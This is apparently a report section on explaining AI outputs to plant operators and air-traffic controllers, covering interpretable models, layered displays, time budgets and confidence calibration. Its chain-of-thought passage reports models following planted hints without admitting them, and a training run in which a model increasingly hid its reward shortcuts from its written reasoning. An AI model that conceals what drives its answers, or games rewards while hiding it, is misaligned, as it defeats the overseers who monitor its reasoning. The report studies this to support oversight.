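Rudin would avoid most of this testing by using a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a score with a few terms. The model is then its own explanation. Rudin argues that a separate explanation can't match a complex model perfectly, because if it did, nobody would need the complex model. If it matches 90% of the time, users can't tell which 10% of the explanations are wrong.

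For structured data with meaningful variables, Rudin rejects the common objection that simple models are less accurate. Rudin cites a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, in which the algorithms' performance on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. The researchers gained much more by reading the models to find and correct errors in the data, and their most accurate models were simple. Rudin also reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs.

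Readable models also help operators combine a prediction with facts the model lacks. An operator who knows that a crew has isolated a nitrogen line can check whether the model's rules include this, and discount the diagnosis if they don't.

There are good arguments for using opaque models. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* points out that simple models can't adequately capture many real problems, and cites the argument that doctors should use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. The same argument could justify using an opaque detector in a plant if it catches more failing pumps.

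*No silver bullet* questions whether people can get good explanations by reading simple models. A decision tree might diagnose a supply failure by checking the valve, the outdoor temperature, the pump and then the flow. If the answer would have been the same at any temperature, the temperature check is redundant, and an operator who reads the whole path will waste time on it. The paper proposes computing a minimal set of conditions that guarantees the answer, which software can do very quickly for decision trees and rule lists.

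An explanation of one output can leave out most of the calculation and still be faithful if it includes the causes that mattered. Barez and colleagues define faithfulness in roughly this way. Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong goes too far, because it applies only to explanations that try to reproduce the whole model.

Rudin's argument nevertheless suits process plants, because most of their data come from named sensors with a physical meaning. It is weaker for camera images, where deep learning is much more accurate. A plant could reasonably require every supplier of a complex model to build a simple one as well and test both on the same faults. If the complex model catches no more faults, there is little reason to accept the extra work of explaining it. Simple models still need some testing. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the scrambling test to an image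 classifier designed to be interpretable, and the classifier's maps changed, as they should.

### Fixed sentences filled from the calculation

Some systems recommend an action by optimising an explicit goal under explicit limits. An assistant that sequences aircraft on a runway might work this way. Developers can explain these recommendations with template text, where software fills in the blanks of a fixed sentence with numbers from the calculation.

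Suppose an optimiser looks for the highest reactor feed that keeps the temperature within its limit until cooling returns. The display could read, "Reduce feed to 60%. At 70%, reactor reaches its temperature limit in 11 minutes." The optimiser has already calculated what would happen at 70%, so the software doesn't have to infer a reason afterwards.

The sentence can still be false if the template cites the wrong limit. To check, the developer removes the temperature limit and runs the optimiser again. If it still recommends 60%, another limit was holding the feed down, perhaps one on the absorber, and the sentence should have cited that limit.

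If the optimiser gets its temperature forecast from a neural network, a template can report the forecast accurately but can't explain it. Even so, templates are probably the best way to explain an optimiser's output, because they are easy to test and read like ordinary control-room messages. Using a language model to reword them would add a new source of error for little benefit.

### Written reasoning in language models

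A language model can write out its reasoning step by step before it answers, which researchers call *chain of thought*. This looks like the ideal explanation because it comes from the model itself and is easy to read, and many developers treat it that way. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought and found that 21.7% made claims that depend on the written reasoning being faithful. Among papers on autonomous systems, the share was 38% (14 of 37).

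The usual test is to plant a shortcut in the model's input and check whether its explanation mentions it. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers inserted a hint such as "the answer is C" into a question. The models usually chose the hinted answer, often when they would have answered differently without it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. In the other cases, they justified their answer without mentioning the hint.

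In a control room, the hint could be a note from the previous shift reading "probably the nitrogen supply again". An assistant might adopt this diagnosis and then justify it with pressure and flow readings. To the operator, this would look like independent confirmation of a colleague's guess.

Part of the mismatch between the explanation and what the model did may arise because a model processes many things in parallel, while the text can describe only one sequence of steps. This mismatch may be growing. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual sequential reasoning.

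Training can also make written reasoning less faithful. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. Over a run in which training acted directly on a model's written reasoning, the share of the model's shortcuts to a high score that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Terms related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of them in the solutions rose by 26%. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

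The run was small and not part of any production model, but the comparison suggests that pressure on the written reasoning was the likely cause. A plant could make the same mistake by having operators rate an assistant's explanations and training it on the ratings. If operators mark down "same as last week's fault", the assistant may stop giving that reason but keep copying last week's diagnosis.

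*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, although models can also keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Barez and colleagues mention a warning that hint tests can overstate how unfaithful reasoning is, and they accept that written reasoning is useful for monitoring. Text that reveals only some misbehaviour still helps an engineer who is looking for signs of it, but an operator who has to act on one diagnosis needs the reasons for that diagnosis to be right.

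Developers can test written reasoning much as they would test a pump explanation. *Position* (2026) describes changing the facts the reasoning presented as decisive and checking whether the answer changes to match. For example, if the assistant attributes its diagnosis to zero nitrogen flow, the developer sets the flow to normal and asks again. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts an error into the reasoning to see whether it affects what follows. If the model still reaches the same answer, that answer probably didn't depend on the written steps.

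### What to show when an explanation fails

The developer should set the pass mark before running the tests, and set it higher where accepting a wrong output would do more harm. What the operator sees then depends on what failed:

| Test result | What to show |
|---|---|
| The explanation is often unfaithful, but the operator has an independent check | The output and the readings to check, under the heading "Check" and without the word "because" |
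| The explanation fails only in known conditions, such as start-up | The explanation at other times; in those conditions, "No verified reason" and the readings to check |
| The explanation fails, and the operator has no independent check | The output alone if a mistake would be cheap; otherwise nothing beyond the conventional alarms |
| The model itself depends on something irrelevant or inadequate | Nothing from the model until the developer has repaired it |

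Removing a reason from the display will probably make operators reject some correct outputs. This is usually less risky than giving them a false reason to accept wrong ones. Where rejecting a correct output is the more dangerous mistake, as with advice to reduce the reactor feed, the developer should find an explanation that passes the check before releasing the system.

The pump monitor belongs in the last row. Changing the message to "serviced 100 hours ago" would make it faithful, but the model would still miss a badly fitted bearing. The plant should take "Pump healthy" off the screen and keep its ordinary vibration alarm until the developer has a model that responds to vibration.

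## Arranging detail in layers by the time available

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still be too long to read before a tank problem shuts down a plant. Designers usually deal with this through *progressive disclosure*, which splits the detail into layers. The first layer gives operators enough to act on, and the reasons and data are a click away or on another screen.

McDermott and Folds (2022), in *Construal level theory in the design of informational systems*, give the navigation app Waze as an example. When there is an accident ahead, a driver can just accept the new route, look at where the accident happened, or read other drivers' comments about it.

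### From word processors to control rooms

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, trace the idea to early word processors and the Xerox Star, an office computer. Designers hid the advanced controls so that beginners would make fewer mistakes. Nielsen, in *Progressive Disclosure*, describes the classic experiment, which Carroll and Carrithers of IBM published in 1984. They blocked the advanced functions of a commercial word processor for some new users, who learned to type a letter faster than beginners with the full version and did better on a comprehension test. Those with the full version spent almost a quarter of their time recovering from errors that the restricted version prevented.

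Process plants commonly arrange their displays in a similar way, with an overview of the whole plant at the top level. Below it are screens for each section, such as the reactor, then for single pieces of equipment, and finally for diagnostic data. A well-designed overview also shows alarms from the lower levels, so operators can see that a pump is in alarm even if nobody has that pump's screen open.

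A word processor can hide features people seldom use, but designers of operator displays should choose which parts of an explanation to hide by the consequences of missing them, not by how often operators look at them. Operators seldom need the reading that contradicts a diagnosis, because the model is usually right, but that reading may be the most important thing on the screen when the model is wrong.

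Springer and Whittaker's own research shows how advice for consumer software can fail in a plant. Their program rated the mood of a text as a person wrote it. One version showed only the overall rating, and another also coloured each word by its effect on the rating. The 100 online participants expected the detailed version to be more accurate, but after trying both they split evenly on which they preferred. In a follow-up with 12 people, some doubted the program because it coloured the word "I" as slightly negative, even though people in a low mood do use "I" more.

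Springer and Whittaker suggest starting with simple feedback that hides possible errors, and adding detail each time the user asks "How was this rating calculated?" This may be reasonable for a mood meter, where, as they acknowledge, mistakes do little harm. But their program was off by an average of about 16 points out of 100, and an operator relying on a model that inaccurate would need to know about its errors from the start.

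### Setting a time budget

To work out how much an operator can read, a designer takes the time left before the decision stops making a difference and subtracts everything else the operator has to do:

reading time = time available − noticing − checking − acting − reserve

In the nitrogen example, the operator has 120 seconds. The times for the separate steps are invented:

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
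| Notice the alarm and find the message | 20 |
| Check the supply-line gauge | 30 |
| Decide and start the backup | 20 |
| Reserve for interruptions | 30 |
| **Left for reading** | **20** |

The designer might allow ten seconds for the first layer and another ten for the reasons behind it. People read ordinary prose at about four words a second, so they can read at most 40 words in ten seconds. An operator also has to relate each reading to the plant, so 20 words is a more realistic limit.

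*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) reports that a sudden, unexpected event usually disrupts a pilot's thinking for about 20 seconds. Operators may have little more time than that to act. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* reports that warnings appeared on the control tower's screens at least 20 seconds before the mid-air collision near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people. The controllers tried to alert both aircraft but could not prevent the accident. A warning that arrives this late should contain only the danger and the action to take.

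Designers should replace invented figures with times measured on a simulator. If they base time limits on the average, many operators will run out of time, so they should use the safer figure of the time within which 95% of operators finish each step.

### Six levels borrowed from military planning

A time budget limits the length of each layer but doesn't determine what goes in it. One proposal is to choose the content using *construal level theory*, a psychological theory which holds that people think about distant things in abstract terms and near things in concrete ones. Someone planning next year's holiday may think about getting some rest, but the night before they leave, they think about passports and socks. Distance can also be spatial or social, or depend on how unlikely an event seems.

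McDermott and Folds used the theory to organise information in military command systems, where a commander may want only the result of a mission while a planner needs the full account. They compare this to baseball, where some people want the final score and a few want every pitch. Their model has six levels, each of which includes the ones before it:

| Level | What it adds | Time to take in |
|---|---|---|
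| 1 | The outcome and the main signs of it | 10 seconds |
| 2 | The main causes | 30 seconds |
| 3 | The sequence of actions and how they led to the outcome | Up to 5 minutes |
| 4 | Background and the main contingencies | Up to 30 minutes |
| 5 | The complete plan or report | Up to 60 minutes |
| 6 | All remaining details, on request | No limit |

This is a conceptual model, and McDermott and Folds say that research still has to establish how effective it is.

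The theory also does not fit emergencies well. A tank about to shut down the operator's own plant is close in both time and space, so the operator should think about it concretely. Yet the six levels give the most abstract information to the person with the least time. Lack of time justifies making the first layer short, but not making it abstract. "Nitrogen valve open, no flow" takes hardly longer to read than "nitrogen supply abnormal", and the operator can check it.

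### The runway assistant at Alicante

*Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) adapted the six levels for tower controllers at Alicante, a Spanish airport with a single runway. The paper's Intelligent Sequence Assistant proposes the order in which aircraft should land and take off. A machine-learning model predicts how many seconds remain until each arriving aircraft lands. An optimiser then looks for the order that gets the last aircraft on or off the runway soonest, within constraints based on the controllers' advice.

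The designers analysed the controllers' tasks, chose the information that sequencing decisions require and sorted it into the six levels. After an early session with controllers, they removed the levels that seemed unnecessary. Four remained:

| Level | What it shows | When | How controllers reach it | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of expected arrivals and departures | Before and during operations | Click to open a separate section | Under 5 seconds |
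| 2 | Each aircraft's place in the sequence and a brief reason for any change | During operations | Place always visible; hover for the reason | Under 10 seconds |
| 3 | The data and steps that led to a change | During operations | Click on the aircraft's sequence number | Under 1 minute |
| 4 | A log of all changes in the session | Afterwards, for review, training and handover | Click to open a separate section | 1 to 5 minutes |

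Controllers can see the recommendation without clicking. A magenta number on each aircraft's electronic strip, the on-screen record of its flight, shows the aircraft's recommended place in the sequence. During a traffic peak, a controller may need only this number and the brief reason, and can examine the steps behind the recommendation when traffic is calmer.

The brief reason is the phrase "Expected time to use the runway" followed by a clock time. If two aircraft swap places, the text also shows the new order. Venditti and colleagues chose this wording from several versions because it was the most concise. One advantage is that an experienced controller can compare the predicted arrival time with their own estimate and may notice if the prediction is wrong.

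But the phrase doesn't give the cause of a swap. An arriving aircraft may have slowed unexpectedly, or a departing one may have started its engines and entered the calculation. To find out, the controller has to open the longer explanation, which takes up to a minute. If the phrase included "arrival slowed", the controller could read the cause in about a second and confirm it on the radar.

The reading times are design targets, and Venditti and colleagues don't report measuring them. They had tested the scheme only in early sessions with simple prototypes, and planned a final test with a realistic prototype for the end of 2025. *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, on CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, records that HAIKU, the project behind the assistant, had completed a first validation of its explanations by February 2024, but gives no results. The project's list of reports, in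 CORDIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*, includes a second validation report on the later work. The scheme is sensible, but its benefits are unproven without figures for how long controllers took to read each level and how often they caught a bad sequence. A designer who wants to copy the four levels should look for those figures in the second validation report.

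### Whether people open the detail when it matters

Layering works only if operators open the detail when they need it. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* tested this in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, on a task much like the vehicle missions of Gegoff and colleagues. The aid was right 80% of the time. The basic display showed only how much weight the aid gave to each criterion, such as fuel use. The detailed display also showed which vehicle the aid rated higher on each criterion, with graphs of its calculations.

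Every student completed some missions with the basic display, some with the detailed one, and 50 in which they could choose. When given the choice, they used the detailed display in 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, or 41% overall. Twelve of the 73 students in the first experiment and 21 of the 88 in the second never chose it. Opening the detail took only a click, caused no delay and added little clutter.

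In the first experiment, students previewed each mission for six seconds and rated its difficulty from 1 to 10 before choosing a display. The missions for which they chose more detail had an average rating of 5.5, compared with 3.9 for the others. A red label marked high-risk missions, where a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. They chose more detail in 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

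Being able to choose did not make the students better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. In the first experiment, the hit rate was 91% when they could choose, compared with 88% for the basic display and 92% for the detailed one. The correct rejection rate did not differ significantly between displays in either experiment. In the second experiment, students nevertheless trusted the aid more when they could choose than when they had only the basic display.

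These results have limits. In the first experiment, the detailed display didn't improve students' judgement even when they always had it, so they had little to gain by choosing it. They also had to choose before they saw the recommendation, so a suspicious recommendation couldn't prompt them to look further. The second experiment is a better test because students could open the detail at any point in a mission. But they were novices with one task, and experienced operators may know better when to look.

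The connection with difficulty is still worrying, because a model can be wrong about a case that looks easy. Springer and Whittaker found something similar with their mood program: people examined the detail mainly when the program's output conflicted with what they expected. If the nitrogen supply failed last week, another "supply failure" may seem so familiar that the operator never opens the layer with the contradictory reading, even though that reading is the best reason to open it.

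Suppose the operators in the invented plant open the detail for 41% of recommendations, and are no more likely to open it when a recommendation is wrong. They would then see the contradictory evidence for only about 12 of the 30 wrong recommendations each month.

### What belongs in the opening layer

Information that could make a reasonable operator reject the output belongs in the opening layer. This includes warnings, evidence against the diagnosis and any limit of the model that applies at the time. For example, "Not tested below −5 °C" should appear beside a diagnosis during a hard frost, but in warm weather it would only take up space. Information that helps operators understand the output without changing their decision can go in a later layer.

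If the contradictory evidence doesn't all fit in the opening layer, that layer should show the strongest item and a count of the rest, such as "2 more readings disagree", because a button labelled "More" gives the operator no reason to press it. If most of the evidence contradicts the diagnosis, the software should withhold the diagnosis and show the readings.

If the space for contrary readings is blank, the operator can't tell whether nothing contradicts the diagnosis or the software didn't check. "Contrary readings: none found (4 checked)" makes this clear. The software also has to keep checking after the message appears. If the supply-line gauge returns to normal a minute later, the opening layer should change at once, just as an alarm appears on the plant overview even when nobody has its screen open.

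Used alone, this test could justify putting everything back on one screen, which designers can avoid by also applying the time budget. If the operator can't take in the essential evidence in ten seconds, they can't judge the output in the time available, and moving some of the evidence behind a button would only hide the problem.

### Who should choose the amount of detail

The amount of detail can be fixed, changed by the operator, or changed by the software. The last two arrangements correspond to what Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, call *adaptable* automation, where the human starts a change, and *adaptive* automation, where the system does. In a hybrid, either can start a change.

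| Who chooses | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The designer, in advance | Operators find the same evidence in the same place every time | Too much detail for an emergency, or too little for an unusual fault |
| The operator | The detail fits the question the operator has | The operator doesn't open the evidence that would reveal an error |
| The software | The operator has one decision fewer to make | The software misjudges what the operator needs and hides it |

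Fixed detail has the most experimental support. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* pools six experiments on the vehicle task in which the designers set the amount of detail. With more detail, people made correct decisions faster and reported less workload. But they again accepted more correct recommendations without rejecting more of the wrong ones, so showing more detail to everyone isn't enough either.

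Letting operators choose when to see detail may save time over making them go through all of it. In an experiment by Vered, Howe and colleagues (2020), reported in *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents*, some participants could ask for detail when they wanted it, while others had to step through all of it in a fixed order. Those who could choose opened the detail in 68% of trials. They decided faster than the others and were about as accurate.

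There is little evidence on software that chooses the level of detail. Venditti and colleagues suggest that AI could one day estimate a controller's mental load and adjust explanations to match. The closest working example is CODA, the air traffic assistant that Veyrié and colleagues describe, but it adapts how much it helps rather than how much it explains. Depending on traffic, tasks and the controller's estimated state, CODA either provides information only, recommends an action and waits for confirmation, or starts a non-critical task unless the controller vetoes it.

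The CODA project reports improvements in workload, stress and fatigue. Its final simulation, described in *Human Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2026), had four controllers. These results don't show whether automatically changing the amount of explanation would help anyone catch an error.

Software that adapts to mental load by removing detail when the operator is busy would take away evidence just when the operator has the least capacity to look for it elsewhere. An interface that rearranges itself can also leave people searching for familiar readings.

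A combination seems best on present evidence, in which the designer fixes the opening layer, operators open the other layers as they wish, and the software may add contradictory evidence to the opening layer but never remove it. This would also suit EASA's objectives EXP-13 to EXP-16, which concern the level, timing and availability of detail.

### Four layers for the nitrogen diagnosis

In this invented example, the low-pressure alarm sounds at 14:03 and the plant will shut down at 14:08. The backup takes three minutes, so the operator has to start it by 14:05.

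| Layer | What the operator sees | Reading time | How to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | "Main nitrogen supply has failed. Start backup by 14:05. Valve open, no flow. Supply-line gauge low. Contrary readings: none of 4 checked." | 10 seconds | Appears with the alarm, beside the tank on the plant diagram |
| Reasons | "Controller failure unlikely: valve opened on command at 14:02. Without backup, plant shuts down at 14:08." | 10 seconds | One click; opens next to the message without covering the tank |
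| Data | Trends for the valve, flow, gauge and tank pressure; date of each sensor's last test; similar past faults | 1 to 5 minutes | A second click, once the pressure is recovering |
| Record | The diagnosis, the operator's actions and the cause that the maintenance crew found | Several minutes | Shift log |

The action layer is slightly over the 20-word limit, so the designer should time operators reading it and, if necessary, cut "Main" or shorten the last line to "Contrary readings: none". The gauge reading should stay because it is the independent check.

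If the supply-line gauge reads normal, the software should no longer present a supply failure as the cause. The action layer might then show the conflict, so that the operator sees it without opening anything: "Nitrogen flow lost, cause unclear. Valve open, no flow, but supply-line gauge normal. Check flow sensor and pipe to tank."

The message also has to change at 14:05, when starting the backup alone will no longer prevent a shutdown. From then on, the action layer should put slowing the methanol pump first, because this makes the remaining nitrogen last longer.

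## Showing how confident the model is

The first layer of the nitrogen message presents "Main nitrogen supply has failed" as fact, although 30 of the aid's 200 recommendations each month are wrong. A *confidence display* shows, alongside an output, how likely that output is to be right. If most of the wrong recommendations are shown with low confidence, operators can use the display to choose which recommendations to check when time is limited.

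### Where the number comes from

A neural network that diagnoses faults usually ends by scoring each type of fault it was trained on. The softmax function turns these scores into shares of 100% by raising *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 3 for a supply failure, 1 for a blocked pipe and 0 for a failed controller become 84%, 11% and 4%.

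These look like probabilities, but the arithmetic doesn't ensure that the supply has failed in 84% of such cases. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) points out that modern networks tend to be overconfident. Softmax also divides the whole 100% among the faults on its list, so a fault that the network never learned gets no share.

Developers can correct the numbers afterwards, using past cases with known causes. Temperature scaling does this by dividing every score by the same number before the conversion. Dividing by 2 turns the shares above into 63%, 23% and 14%. Isotonic regression instead replaces each raw number with the share of past outputs with similar numbers that were right, and keeps the result from falling as the raw number rises.

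When Nizri and colleagues applied isotonic regression to a rain-forecasting model, its calibration error fell from 0.089 to 0.008, while its accuracy stayed at about 80%. The method brought the stated probabilities closer to how often it actually rained, without making the model much better at telling wet days from dry ones.

### Measuring calibration

To draw a *reliability diagram*, the developer groups outputs by their stated confidence and plots one point per group, with the average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct outputs on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it show that the model is overconfident.

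The *expected calibration error* (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of outputs in group *b*, and *N* is the number in all groups. Suppose the invented plant's aid sorts its 200 monthly recommendations into two bands. The high band, which the display marks 90%, holds 150 recommendations, of which 141 are right (94%). The low band, marked 60%, holds 50, of which 29 are right (58%). The error is

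(150/200) × |0.94 − 0.90| + (50/200) × |0.58 − 0.60| = 0.035

This is a good result, but a low ECE does not make a display useful. An aid that marked every recommendation 85% would have an ECE of zero, because 170 of the 200 are right, but it would not help operators find the wrong ones. A buyer should also ask how much accuracy differs between the bands, which here is 36 percentage points.

People can learn to correct for miscalibrated confidence scores if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 online participants used an AI's stated confidence to judge whether its answer was right. When the AI was overconfident, participants judged correctly in 55% of the first ten trials and 87% of the last ten. Some participants had an AI whose confidence was reversed, so that high confidence meant a wrong answer was more likely, and 44% of them failed to learn the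 pattern.

This does not justify leaving the correction to operators. The AI in the experiment was wrong half the time, and participants learned the truth immediately after each of 50 trials. Operators see fewer errors, often learn the cause days later, and may have to start again whenever the supplier updates the model.

### How a calibrated average hides errors

Calibration is measured over a whole set of cases, so a model can be well calibrated on average but badly miscalibrated in some conditions. Suppose 12 of the 150 high-band recommendations came during a hard frost and only six of those were right, while 135 of the other 138 were right. The band's accuracy is still 94%, so the reliability diagram looks fine, but a "90%" diagnosis made in a frost is right only half the time.

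An aid trained only on summer data has no examples that would teach it to be less confident in a frost. Developers can look for such gaps by measuring calibration separately for cold weather, start-up, low production and other conditions. This only finds problems in conditions that somebody thought to separate and that occurred often enough to measure. To catch problems in other conditions, the software needs a way to recognise that conditions are unfamiliar, whatever its diagnosis and confidence.

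### Low confidence, bad data and unfamiliar conditions

A designer could fold every kind of doubt into a single percentage, but the operator has to respond differently to each:

| Problem | Message | Operator's response |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence: the readings are sound and familiar but fit more than one fault | "Supply failure or blocked pipe" | Take the reading that separates the two |
| Bad input: a sensor is missing, stuck or in conflict with another | "Flow reading unchanged since 13:40. No diagnosis." | Use a different instrument and report the sensor |
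| Outside the operating domain: the model was not tested in these conditions | "−8 °C outside. Diagnosis not tested below −5 °C." | Set the diagnosis aside and follow the ordinary alarm procedure |

If the display only lowered its confidence from 90% to 60% because the flow sensor had stuck, the operator might check the flow instead of the sensor. Aviation already treats conflicting data as a separate problem. SKYbrary's *SE034* (2022) lists safety features for new aircraft designs, including detecting and announcing conflicting attitude, airspeed and altitude data.

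Software can use simple rules to catch many bad inputs, such as a reading that is impossible, hasn't changed for ten minutes or disagrees with a second sensor. Unfamiliar conditions are harder to detect. The software can check whether the outdoor temperature is within the tested range, but a combination of readings may be new even when each is within its own range, such as a pump at full speed behind a nearly closed valve. The software can also measure how far the current set of readings is from the nearest sets in the training data, and warn the operator above some distance. Setting that distance too low produces false warnings, and no setting will detect a change that the sensors don't record, such as a different grade of methanol.

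When either warning appears, the display should remove the confidence figure, because the tests that established what it means no longer apply. The operator also needs training in how to respond, which EASA covers in EXP-18 and EXP-19.

### Accurate labels with no overall benefit

Showing people a model's confidence may not improve their decisions, even when that confidence is well calibrated. The most careful test is *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, in which 131 students each completed 200 missions. In each mission, they had up to 25 seconds to choose between two uninhabited vehicles with the help of an aid that was right 75% of the time. They learned afterwards whether they and the aid had been right.

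Every student did 100 missions with a basic display and 100 with a more transparent one, which also showed the aid's calculations. For 67 of the students, each recommendation was labelled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The researchers told these students that the labels meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being correct. In each block of 100 missions, 45 of the 50 highly confident recommendations and 30 of the 50 somewhat confident ones were correct, exactly matching those figures.

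| | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| No label, basic display | 85% | 72% |
| No label, transparent display | 91% | 73% |
| Label, basic display | 87% | 72% |
| Label, transparent display | 91% | 73% |

Transparency raised the hit rate but not the correct rejection rate, as in earlier experiments on this task. The confidence label had no significant effect on either rate, or on decision time, workload or trust.

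The label affected the students' decisions. When it read "somewhat confident", they rejected 74% of the wrong advice, compared with 64% when it read "highly confident". But they also accepted less of the right advice, 87% compared with 91%, and took longer to decide. They were warier of all the advice labelled "somewhat confident", but no better at telling which of it was right. Because the two labels were equally common, the extra caution under one and the extra acceptance under the other roughly cancelled out.

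There was no sign that the label "somewhat confident" worked better with the transparent display, where it could have prompted students to check the aid's calculations. Students rejected 75% of the wrong low-confidence advice with the calculations on screen and 74% without them.

### When low confidence should change a decision

Part of the explanation may be that 60% is still better than a coin toss. Suppose a recommendation is right with probability *p*, that accepting a wrong one costs *W*, and that rejecting a right one costs *R*. Accepting then costs (1 − *p*)*W* on average, and rejecting costs *pR*. An operator with nothing else to go on should accept when

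*p* > *W* / (*W* + *R*)

If the two mistakes are equally serious, the threshold is 50%. Both labels the students saw were above it, so the label alone gave them no reason to reject anything. It could help only by prompting them to check more effectively. The students could check, since they had chosen the right vehicle in more than 80% of their unaided practice missions, but the label didn't make their checks more accurate.

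The result was different in a study of pilots, where low-confidence advice fell well below the threshold. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, studied 30 instructor pilots who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others saw its confidence continually updated. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

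According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, this aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% when it was low. Because there were only two possible responses, a pilot who always did the opposite of the low-confidence advice would be right 75% of the time. Some pilots did this, and so rejected the low-confidence advice that was correct. If testing shows that an aid is this inaccurate at some confidence level, its designer should probably stop it from making recommendations at that level rather than expect operators to reverse them.

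The ship experiment in which confidence figures made no difference fits this explanation, because the aid was right more often than not even in its lowest confidence band. *When Transparency Fails* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2022) first reported the result. In the fuller paper by Pharmer and colleagues, students who saw the figures followed 61% of the wrong recommendations and those who didn't followed 51%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups followed the aid less on harder problems, so they seem to have noticed where it made mistakes without needing the figures.

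The threshold can't be the full explanation, because the pilots were professionals who saw a changing graph, while the students were novices who saw a label or a percentage. But it is still useful for a designer to calculate before building a confidence display. If every confidence band falls on the same side of the threshold and operators can't check the output, the display can't improve their decisions.

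### Experts and confident errors

A confidence display can make errors harder to catch when the model's confidence is high. The scoping review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found only two studies of displayed certainty. In one, the display improved clinicians' diagnoses overall, but they did worse when it showed high certainty. In the other, explanations helped experts when the AI's certainty was low but did not help non-experts, which suggests that a low-confidence warning is most useful to people who know what to check.

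Experts also accept wrong outputs when the display shows the model's uncertainty. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells after seeing a model's prediction and an uncertainty score. They agreed with the model in 12 of the 30 responses where it was wrong. The study was tiny and had no comparison without the score, so it can't show whether the score helped or hurt. After the experts saw an explanation of the uncertainty, their confidence tended to rise for correct predictions and fall for wrong ones, though the results were mixed in one group of cases.

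A larger experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found no such benefit. About 200 people were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, and explaining the uncertainty did not change this. The plant's display should therefore keep the evidence against a diagnosis in the opening layer for both confidence bands. Nine of the month's 30 wrong recommendations are in the high band, where operators will be least inclined to look for that evidence.

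### Percentages, words and trends

A percentage is precise, and developers can test it directly, but people may not take it at face value. Prospect theory, from behavioural economics, holds that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. Nizri and colleagues use its standard formula for the perceived probability,

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

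with γ = 0.71, an estimate for people in the United States. A stated 90% then feels like 79%, and a stated 10% like 17%.

One study tested a correction that adjusts the displayed probability so that people perceive the true one; a real 80% appears as roughly 90%. In a rain experiment, 150 online participants said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity, and a second experiment concerned loans. Calibration alone did not bring people's decisions into line with the forecasts, but calibration plus the correction brought them significantly closer. Reported trust did not change.

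Control rooms should not copy this. An operator who keeps count would find that predictions marked "90%" are right eight times in ten, and could reasonably stop believing the display. Agreeing with a model more often also doesn't help when the model is wrong. Training operators on what 80% means in their own plant would be slower, but it wouldn't require showing them a false figure.

Verbal bands such as "high" and "low" are quicker to read, but operators may misjudge where one band ends and the next begins, so they need to know how accurate the model is in each. The choice between words and numbers may not matter much. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites two experiments in which people judged, with an automated aid, whether an image had more blue or orange dots. A numerical rating, odds such as 39:1 and a percentage all failed to improve how they used the aid. Graded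 alarms have done better, possibly because the people using them had a second task and less time to check.

A trend shows whether confidence is rising, falling or fluctuating. It suits situations that develop over several minutes, such as icing, and may help operators notice that their first response isn't working. Instability is also informative. In *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors examined the oesophagus with an AI's help. When they wrongly changed their minds to match the AI, its assessment had often been unstable. The study did not test a confidence display, but a plant could easily add a line such as "diagnosis changed 3 times in the last minute". Operators with two minutes to act on a nitrogen failure would get more from that line than from a graph.

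### Certainty in a language model's words

An assistant built on a language model may write that the supply has "almost certainly" failed. The model generates that phrase the same way as the rest of its text, and nobody knows how accurate it is unless someone has counted how often "almost certainly" turns out to be right. Operators are likely to read the phrase as they would a colleague's judgement.

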